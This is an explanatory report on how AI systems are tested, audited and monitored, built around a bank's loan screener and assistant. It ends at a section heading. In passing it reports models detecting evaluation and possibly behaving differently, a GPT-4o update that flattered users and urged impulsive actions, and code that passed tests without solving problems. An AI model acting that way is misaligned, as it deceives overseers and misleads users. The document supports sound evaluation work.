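# How AI systems are checked against their objectives: testing, auditing and monitoring for safety, fairness and robustness

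## What it means to check an AI system against an objective

AI evaluation means gathering evidence on whether an artificial intelligence system meets a stated objective. Companies evaluate the systems they build or buy, regulators ask for the results, and researchers, journalists and specialist firms examine systems from outside. Accuracy is one common objective, and safety, fairness and robustness are others that each need their own measurements. Safety means that a system neither causes serious harm nor helps people cause it. Fairness concerns differences in how a system treats groups of people. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when inputs are unusual, damaged or hostile. Evaluators test a system on inputs they choose, audit it as independent examiners, and monitor it while people use it.

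The example throughout is a bank with two AI systems. One is a loan screener, a model that recommends whether to approve or refuse an application. Its developers trained it on records of past loans. The other is an assistant for staff and customers, built on a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). The assistant can look up accounts, write to customers and make changes in the bank's systems. The bank wants both systems to be safe, fair and robust, and it has to work out what those words mean for each.

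### Why reading the code is not enough

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rule. If the bank's policy is to refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, an examiner can find the line that does this and compare it with the policy. The screener has no such line because its developers instead wrote a learning program, which adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fitted the past records. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) attribute the difference to the decision logic coming from the training data. A fault may therefore be in the data, in the learning program or in the framework, the software library underneath it. Even if the learning program is flawless, the screener can still refuse the wrong people because the labels in the old records were biased. *Engineering Trustworthy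 Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) similarly notes that the usual techniques for validating software assume an examiner can trace each output to written source code.

Reading the training data instead does not solve the problem. A dataset may be partly unavailable or too large to review, according to the *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and training examples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Engineers often check a complex system piece by piece, but a learned model's errors tend to arise from data, program and framework together. Checking therefore mostly means running the system and observing it, and NIST warns that the results will often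 be tendencies or likelihoods.

The objective is also hard to state in full. The bank trains a model largely because it cannot write down everything that makes an applicant creditworthy. The assistant's objective is even harder to state, because nobody has a complete list of what a helpful and harmless assistant should do in every conversation.

### From objective to verdict

Evaluators judge whether a system meets an objective by using a criterion, a measurable condition that stands in for the objective. Suppose the bank's objective is that the screener should not disadvantage women. The bank's criterion is that approval rates for men and women may differ by at most 10 percentage points. For evidence, it runs the screener on 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women. The screener approves 640 of the men and 570 of the women, a gap of 7 points. The verdict is that the screener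 meets the criterion on these applications.

Each step can go wrong. The criterion may be a poor stand-in for the objective, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. The sample may also differ from the people who apply next year. Zhang and colleagues' definition of correctness makes this second gap explicit:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

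Here h(x) is the model's answer for a case x, c(x) is the true answer, and D is the distribution of future cases. Correctness, E(h), is the probability that the two answers agree. Testers don't have the future cases, so they compute the share of m existing cases on which the answers agree. That share is informative about E(h) only to the extent that the m cases resemble the future ones. The bank also lacks some of the true answers, because it never learned whether the people it turned away would have repaid. This is an instance of the test oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the right output.

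### Verification and validation

Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation is checking whether it does what its users need. NIST takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. It adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case and the organisation.

The screener with the 7-point gap passes verification. Suppose the bank then discovers that the screener refuses women with sound credit records more often than men with the same records. The screener still meets the specification, which covered only approval rates, but it does not do what the bank wanted. An outside supplier could have verified the screener from the written requirements alone, but noticing this second problem required knowing what the bank was trying to achieve.

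*Verification and validation* (often "V&V") assume that someone has already connected requirements to measurements. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) notes that AI standards also assume a path from hazards to requirements, then to metrics, and then to traceable evidence. None of the earlier work it reviews defines such a path in a form that a machine could check from end to end.

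The vocabulary is unsettled and varies between fields. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for the data on which they tune a learning algorithm's settings, which has little to do with users' needs. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for testing, verification and validation, as does NIST's outline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead uses "assessment" as the umbrella term, and "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and requested comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

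### Testing, audit and monitoring

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and scoring what it does. Xia and Zhu count an activity as testing only if the system is run, so reading its documentation can be part of an evaluation but is not a test. Developers do most testing before release, usually with access to the code, data and weights. They would test the screener on applications not used in training, and the assistant on requests they write themselves, including some in which they pose as fraudsters. Deliberately searching for failures in this way is called red-teaming.

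An audit is an examination against set criteria by people independent of those who built the system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require a concrete target and the aim of holding someone to account. Auditors can work before, during or after deployment, and they may run the same tests as the developers. Their independence makes the work an audit, and a separate team inside the same company can be independent enough. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if there is a contract with the organisation under audit and external if there is none. A consultancy hired by a bank to audit its system is therefore internal, while a journalist who tests a screening system with invented applications is external. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the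 process of building it.

Monitoring is the continued observation of a system in use, through its live inputs, outputs and logs, usually by the organisation that operates it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as starting when a system goes into at least partial operation, and gives several reasons why tests before release cannot replace monitoring. Controlled test environments leave out much of what real users do, the same input can produce different outputs at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently outside evaluations.

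Banks already divide the work this way. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, assigns testing to developers, sometimes together with the model's users. Validation generally comes before first use. Monitoring then shows whether the model still performs well when products, clients and markets change. Internal audit assesses whether all this work is rigorous but does not repeat it. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers the loan screener but not the assistant, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank has to choose suitable controls for the assistant under its own risk management.

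What an evaluator can conclude also depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

- Black-box access: the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access: the evaluator can inspect the weights and internal activity and can train the model further.
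- Outside-the-box access: the evaluator receives information about development and deployment, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

Grey-box access varies. At its broadest, an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, since an auditor may have a full set of documents but be unable to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classes source code and the training procedure as white-box rather than outside-the-box access, so an audit report that mentions "white-box access" needs to specify what the auditors saw. Even the bank may never receive the underlying code, data or methodology if it bought the screener from a vendor, as the Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges.

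### Six paradigms of evaluation

Researchers have developed many ways of evaluating AI, often in groups that had little contact with each other. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six paradigms, meaning families of studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions.

| Paradigm | Papers | What evaluators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
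| Benchmarking | 72 | Run systems on the same standard tasks and compare overall scores | Scores depend on the particular test items, which can leak into training data |
| Evals | 13 | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming | Failure to find a flaw does not show that there is none |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Infer an underlying ability from patterns in the answers | Theories of human psychology may not fit AI systems |
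| Exploratory | 18 | Design a few tests of one hypothesis about a system's behaviour | Narrow findings are hard to combine |
| Real-world impact | 4 | Measure what changes when people use a system, often in trials | Studies take longer than the release of new systems |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 10 | Seek bounds or guarantees on behaviour | Evaluators need a deep understanding of the system |

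ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is a typical benchmark. A typical exploratory study found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". TEVV comes from methods for checking conventional software, and its practitioners work mostly on self-driving cars and systems that learn by trial and error.

Burden and colleagues told the paradigms apart by annotating each paper on eleven dimensions. Three concern the study's goals: the property of interest, the way the study summarises behaviour, and whether its subject is a whole system, a component or an algorithm. Five concern its method: whether it reports raw observations or estimates a hidden trait, where its tasks come from, whether the tasks stay fixed or adapt to earlier answers, what the scorer compares an answer with, and whether the system picks an answer or produces one. Whether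 the system picks or produces its answer turned out not to separate the paradigms. The other three dimensions record who evaluates, why, and from which discipline.

An average is a good way to summarise the screener's accuracy over thousands of applications, but it would hide a single conversation in which the assistant gives a customer's file to a stranger. To catch that, the bank needs to look at the worst cases, which studies in the Evals and TEVV paradigms tend to report.

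The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. The 57% for benchmarking could be too high or too low as an estimate for the whole field. Burden and colleagues chose the papers themselves, favoured the previous five years, and concede that the field's attention to language models may have inflated the benchmarking figure. They also looked for studies that differed from one another, which should have raised the share of the rarer kinds. The scarcity of real-world impact studies is more credible, because they found only four despite looking for variety.

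The survey leaves out interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because its definition of evaluation covers behaviour and societal impact. Looking inside the assistant for signs of deception would therefore fall outside all six paradigms, even though it would produce evidence about safety.

Another classification, by Zhang and colleagues, comes from software testing. It sorts studies by the property under test, the component that may contain the fault, the step in the testing workflow and the application. The components include the training data, which Burden and colleagues do not list as a subject. Including the data helps with repairs, because a bank that traces a gap in approval rates to biased labels knows what to fix. But the classification is dated, since around 120 of its 144 papers concern learning from labelled examples, which is how the screener was trained, and none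 of the systems it discusses resembles the assistant.

Birhane and colleagues studied auditing by collecting 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and looking at the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They separate audits of products, models and algorithms from audits of datasets and of "ecosystems", the communities and institutions around a system. They also followed what happened after the audits and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to bring about. Zhang and colleagues would count the bank's approval-gap calculation as a fairness test whoever did it, but Birhane and colleagues would call it an audit only if someone independent of the screener's builders did it to hold the bank to account.

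The rest of this report starts with how to choose a criterion, then describes tests on samples of inputs and the use of AI models to score them. It then covers robustness, fairness and safety, each with its own measurements, followed by behaviour that ordinary tests miss, audits, and monitoring. It ends with the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the limits of what all these methods can establish.

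## Turning an objective into a measurable criterion

The bank's limit of 10 percentage points on the approval gap suits a fairness objective, but accuracy, robustness and safety need criteria of a different mathematical form. The form determines whether the bank has to draw a random sample, build pairs of cases or search for failures.

### Four mathematical forms

Ordinary performance is an average over inputs:

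A(h) = average of s(h, x), for x drawn from D

Here s(h, x) is the score for the output of model h on case x, and D is again the distribution of future cases. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, A(h) equals the correctness E(h) defined earlier. The bank needs only a fairly small random sample of applications that resemble future ones. If the screener is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well) runs from about 88% to 92%.

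Fairness between groups is a difference between two averages:

G(h) = | Pr[approve | man] − Pr[approve | woman] |

The screener's 7-point gap was measured on only 1,000 applications from each sex, so its interval is wide, from about 3 to 11 points, and the gap among future applicants could exceed the limit of 10. If the approval rates stayed the same, the bank would need a little over 2,000 applications from each sex to bring the top of the interval below 10. Extra applications from men would not help much if the bank had few from women.

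Fairness can also be measured by the difference in the screener's output between two matched applications, | h(x) − h(x′) |, where x′ is the same as x except for the applicant's sex. The bank can create these pairs by editing real applications, then run the screener on both versions. Researchers have defined many variants of both kinds of measure, and some of them conflict.

Robustness is the worst result within a set of allowed changes:

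R(h) = average over x of the lowest s(h, x′), for x′ in S(x)

S(x) contains every version of case x that the system should handle equally well, such as an application with a misspelt employer or an income that is off by 1%. A random sample of S(x) will probably miss the worst version. If 20 fields on the form can each take three acceptable values, a single application has about 3.5 billion versions. The bank therefore has to search for the most damaging changes, usually with a program that looks for ones that flip the decision. Any flip it finds is a certain failure, but a better search might still find one it missed, and only a mathematical proof covering all of S(x) can rule that out.

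Safety is usually a bound on a rare, severe outcome:

Pr[severe harm in a conversation] ≤ ε

Suppose the bank's objective is that the assistant gives a customer's file to a stranger in at most 1 of 100,000 conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the bank would need about 300,000 conversations typical of real use without a single failure. A stricter objective is that the assistant never does this. Testing only some of the possible conversations can't prove that the assistant meets this objective, although a single failure would show that it doesn't.

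Red-teaming finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it does not measure how common they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that a benchmark samples from a declared distribution, whereas red-teamers change the distribution as they discover new attacks. If red-teamers found ten successful attacks on the assistant, the bank would have ten failures to repair, but it could not tell from them whether the failure rate is above or below 1 in 100,000.

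With any of these forms, the bank compares an uncertain estimate with a threshold. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose treating each objective as a constraint and estimating the risk that the system violates it, both before and after release. The bank's fairness criterion might then require 95% confidence that the gap is at most 10 points. The screener with the 7-point gap would fail this criterion because 2,000 applications are too few to give that confidence.

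### Construct validity

A precise estimate is of little use if it measures the wrong property. In the 1950s, psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. The same problem arises if a vendor offers the bank an assistant whose high "safety" score comes from 500 requests for instructions on making weapons. None of the requests concerns customer data, so the test has poor content validity, meaning that it leaves out important parts of the property. The score may also fail to predict how the assistant behaves with real customers, in which case the test has poor predictive validity.

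*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring rule, and what its makers claimed.

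Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review says that 12.3% took all their items from easily obtained data and another 27.0% took some, though a later passage gives 27.0% as the total. Convenient data can subtly distort results. For example, an exam that students take without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

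Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist and tried it on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | What they found in GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the property | The definition is clear, but it mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that property | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score, and the calculator is not built into the benchmark |
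| Use representative items | Problems are diverse and people checked them, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a concern, since the makers wrote new problems |
| Prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data) | There are no held-out items, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The sample is large, and results cover several runs with standard deviations |
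| Analyse the errors | The makers did not do this |
| Justify validity | The makers compare it with other sets of problems, but do not explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

The review concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. The review's percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because most articles were coded by one expert. On the 46 articles that two experts coded, agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are often the ones a buyer sees. It mostly records what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

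### Checking validity with data

Researchers have since tried to measure validity from the scores themselves. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities:

B = LF + E

B holds the models' scores, F their hidden abilities, L the extent to which each task draws on each ability, and E the measurement error. Kearns fitted this to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks. The ordinary version produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. This factor rose with the number of weights in a model, and Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for size rather than a measure of general ability. Kearns's alternative lets abilities depend explicitly on size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve. It yields three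 substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

The results support this argument only in part. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but no term for size divided the variation in almost the same way, so the curve seems to have done more than the size term to break up the dominant factor. The new model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). None of the tasks concerned safety.

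Researchers also disagree about where the list of abilities should come from. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting from a theory of human abilities, predicting which scores should rise together, and checking the predictions. Kearns thinks that importing such theories whole would distort them, because LLMs, unlike people, improve predictably with size and may have seen the test during training.

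Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a simpler method and included safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable or tightly clustered scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Two benchmarks of the same property should produce similar rankings (convergence), and benchmarks of different properties should produce less similar ones (discrimination). Correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were often weak, and for refusal and bias they were frequently around zero or negative. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks showed weak discrimination instead, because the two kinds agreed with each other about as closely as with benchmarks of their own kind.

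Desai and colleagues jointly estimated how strongly a shared scoring format and a shared property predict that two tests will produce similar rankings. The effect of format was about twice as large (a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for property).

They found that the rankings produced by BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, but a good score in a vendor's brochure gives a bank only weak evidence that the assistant treats men and women alike.

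Weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is badly made. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, "bias" may cover several properties that need not correlate. Their analysis also does not control for general ability, which could raise many scores at once. Still, because of these studies, a buyer such as the bank could now reasonably ask a vendor whether a safety score agrees with other measures of the same property, and expect a numerical answer. Bean and colleagues' checklist, by contrast, relies mainly on the benchmark makers' own arguments.

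### A proxy and its goal in a mammography trial

Even a valid measurement may capture a step toward the goal rather than the goal itself. Breast cancer screening, for example, is meant to prevent serious illness and death. Deaths take years to count, so researchers also count the cancers that screening detects and the interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* states that higher sensitivity should lead to fewer interval cancers and more effective treatment.

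*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more.

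The trial still met its main criterion. It was designed to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse on interval cancers, not whether it was better, and a rise of 18% is just inside that margin. Interval cancers are so rare that the trial would have needed five to six times as many women to make a 12% fall statistically significant. The bank would have the same difficulty showing that a new assistant discloses fewer files than the old one.

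The published rates also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and treating them earlier could help. Others might never have caused harm. Higher sensitivity is therefore good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but weaker evidence that it improves women's health.

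### Goodhart's law

A proxy becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised his observation into the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, whose scores stop reflecting ability when developers train on the test items, report results selectively or tune a model to please its raters.

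Chance alone can produce the effect. Suppose the bank builds 200 versions of its screener, all with a true approval gap of 7 points, and tests each on a fresh sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The version that scored best would typically show a gap of only about 1 point. If the bank picked that version and reported its measured gap, it would understate the true gap by about 6 points.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes when this becomes dangerous. Let G be how good a model really is, M its measured score, and ξ the measurement error, M − G. Selecting for high M picks out models with high G, high ξ or both. Selection remains useful if very large values of G are more common than very large errors, because the top scorers really are better. If very large errors are more common, selecting harder eventually stops improving G and, in the worst case, lowers it.

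Ulurmak and Kurban use an established classification with four kinds of Goodhart effect. The 200 screeners illustrate the regressional kind, in which selection favours lucky errors. In an extremal effect, the link between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values. A causal effect arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate, as when the bank raises its approval rate for women by giving them loans they cannot repay. An adversarial effect arises when other people pursue their own aims, as when applicants learn which answers the screener rewards. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a symptom alone does not identify the kind, and that not every rise in a score is a Goodhart effect.

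AI systems that write code can meet a criterion without achieving its objective. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and its automated grader accepts a solution if it passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, because they were badly written, broke other code or did not solve the problem.

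Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for the models' solutions was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

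METR did not establish how much of the gap comes from optimisation. Part of the gap was probably there from the beginning, because the tests never measured code quality. But developers had used the benchmark as a standard measure of progress since 2024, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement.

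An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model shows the role of optimisation more clearly. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main signal, according to a statement that Futurism quoted in *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

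### Why fairness has legal thresholds and safety mostly does not

For some fairness objectives, regulators have already set a threshold. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on hiring, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The bank could use the same rule, although it was not written for lending. The screener's approval rate for women is 89% of the rate for men, so the screener would pass.

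The four-fifths rule uses a ratio and the bank's own criterion uses a difference, so a screener can meet one and fail the other. If the screener approved 20% of men and 12% of women, the gap would be 8 points, which satisfies the bank's criterion, but the ratio would be 60%, which is below the rule's 80% minimum.

Such thresholds are practical because hiring and lending leave records of comparable decisions, so anyone with the records can count the decisions for each group and calculate the ratio. People can still disagree about what to count. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the false positives of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, but the developer defended the tool using a different measure of fairness.

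Safety has fewer agreed definitions. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much of the work on it assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Severe harms are also rare and varied, so regulators seldom have a rate they could compare across companies. What counts as unsafe also depends on the use. For example, reading out an account balance is part of the assistant's job when the customer asks, but doing so for a stranger is a serious breach. Given the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found, a law that demanded a minimum score for "refusal" could pass or fail the same model depending on the benchmark.

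Vadlamani and colleagues expect that workable specifications will have to be specific to each domain, as they already are in environmental and financial law. Until one exists for assistants like the bank's, the bank has to choose its own limit and defend it. Even a limit of one disclosed file per 100,000 conversations would allow 20 disclosures a year at 2 million conversations a year.

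## Testing on a sample of inputs

Suppose the bank wants to know how often its assistant answers customers' questions correctly. It writes 400 questions, puts them to the assistant, marks the answers and finds that 320, or 80%, are right. It then has to infer how well the assistant will answer the millions of questions that customers will ask. Most tests of AI systems follow the same steps: choose inputs, run the system, decide which outputs are right, summarise the results and draw a conclusion about inputs outside the sample. Zhang and colleagues add that developers should repeat earlier tests after every repair, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

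### Choosing the inputs

A random sample of real inputs works well when the criterion is an average, but it contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of loan applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 1,000 applications will include only about 20 from self-employed people. The bank can instead draw 200 applications from self-employed people and 800 from everyone else. Suppose the screener is right on 140 of the 200 (70%) and 728 of the 800 (91%). The plain average is 86.8%, which is too low because self-employed applicants make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of all applicants. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 91% = 90.6%.

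Real records contain only situations that have already occurred, so testers also generate inputs. They may write them by hand, edit real ones or use fuzzing, in which a program produces large numbers of random or altered inputs and checks for failures. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes several fuzzing tools for neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple computing units. One of them, TensorFuzz, outperformed random testing, but no fuzzer is guaranteed to reach a particular situation.

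Generated inputs can be unrealistic. DeepTest tests driving systems on road images that it has blurred, rescaled or otherwise altered, and researchers found these images too artificial for testing real-world systems. A fuzzer for the screener might generate a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. Like red-teaming, even plausible generated cases can expose failures but not measure how common they are.

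### Deciding which outputs are right

A test oracle is whatever determines whether the output for a given input is right. Testers of conventional software usually write down the expected output in advance. They often can't do this for a learned model, because people build such models to answer questions whose answers they don't already know.

The simplest oracle is a reference answer for each input. For the screener, this is whether the applicant repaid, which the bank knows only for people it approved. It could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and see who repays, at the cost of some bad loans. For the assistant, a question about an account balance has one right answer, but a complaint can have many acceptable replies. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe this difficulty as typical of language models. The bank can restrict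 part of the test to tasks with a checkable result, such as a transfer that should appear in the account records. People or another AI model must score the rest.

Paying people to label outputs is expensive. A tool called DeepGini reduces the work by finding cases in which a model gives similar probabilities to several answers, so that people can label the most likely mistakes first. This exposes faults sooner, but the error rate among the selected cases will overstate the model's overall error rate.

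#### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing does not need a right answer for each input. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. The expected effect is a metamorphic relation. One for the loan screener is:

If x′ is the same as x except for a higher income, then h(x′) ≥ h(x)

Here h(x) is the screener's score for application x, and the screener approves any application that scores at least 0.60. Suppose an applicant earning $30,000 scores 0.62. The bank changes only the income, to $33,000, and the score falls to 0.57. The screener would approve the applicant at the lower income and refuse them at the higher one. The bank doesn't know whether this person would repay, but if the relation is sound, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. If the same thing happens with 46 of 2,000 applications, the bank has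 found faulty decisions in 2.3% of the pairs without using any reference answers.

However, the relation itself may be unsound. If applicants who reported unusually high incomes for their occupation had often exaggerated, a lower score could be reasonable. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, separates necessary relations from expected ones. The screener would violate a necessary relation, and so have a fault, if its decisions changed when the bank submitted the same applications in a different order. The income relation is only expected, so a violation means that the screener differs from what its users want, which is a problem for validation rather than verification.

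Seca lists 21 metamorphic relations from earlier research. Many involve changing the training data and retraining the model, for example by reordering the columns or adding a column with the same value in every row. Such changes test the learning program rather than one trained model. *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization* (Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2022) cites earlier studies in which such tests, using six relations, found real bugs in three machine-learning tools, and others that found real faults in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit.

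Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one. For example, a screener that approved everybody would satisfy the income relation. The matched pairs the bank can use to measure fairness are a special case of metamorphic testing.

#### Comparing several systems

Testers can also use differential testing, in which they give the same input to several systems and investigate any disagreement. It works best when the outputs should be identical, as when the same model runs on two software frameworks. Seca reports that Audee, a tool that makes such comparisons, found 26 previously unknown bugs in deep-learning frameworks.

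If the bank compares its screener with a vendor's and the two disagree, a loan officer has to examine the application to find out which one is wrong. Agreement can also be misleading because, as Marijan and Gotlieb point out, separately built systems may make the same mistakes. Two screeners trained on the same biased records would probably refuse many of the same creditworthy women.

Sometimes the comparison exposes a problem in the reference answers. Seca gives the example of pictures labelled "velvet", which several image-recognition models kept getting wrong. Velvet is a material, and the label often did not name the most recognisable thing in the picture.

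### Coverage measures

Testers of conventional software measure what share of the code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a learned model. Srinivasan and Kanewala note that a machine-learning program is usually a short sequence of calls to a software library, so a single input can run all of it.

Neuron coverage is an attempt to adapt the idea to neural networks:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons in the network

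DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage in 2017, found thousands of wrong behaviours in driving systems. But it also compared several networks with one another, so its success does not establish that coverage helped find the faults. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a 2018 study by Sun, Huang and Kroening that gives a stronger reason to doubt the measure. Testers can easily assemble a set of inputs that activates every neuron, yet the network may still fail on trivially altered inputs.

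Neuron coverage treats each neuron separately, but a network's output depends on combinations of neurons. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, yet two inputs can be enough to activate all ten. Sun and colleagues proposed measures that follow how features in one layer affect the next, and other researchers have counted combinations of neurons or looked for unusually high and low activations. Counting combinations quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Low neuron coverage may be a useful hint that the test inputs are too similar, but full coverage is not evidence that a model is sound.

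Mutation testing measures more directly whether a test can detect faults. The tester plants faults and counts how many the test catches. A tool called DeepMutation plants them in the training data and retrains the model. The bank could swap the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels on 5% of its records, train a second screener on them and check whether it does worse than the first on the bank's usual test. However, planted faults may not resemble real ones.

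Srinivasan and Kanewala used planted faults to compare ways of choosing which metamorphic relations to run first. Prioritizing the relations that changed the data most detected up to 40% more faults than prioritizing by code coverage. A bank with limited time for testing would probably do better to aim for varied test data than for high code coverage.

### Error bars

The assistant's score of 80% would have been slightly different with another 400 questions. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For n independent questions and a score of p, it is:

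SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

#### Questions in groups

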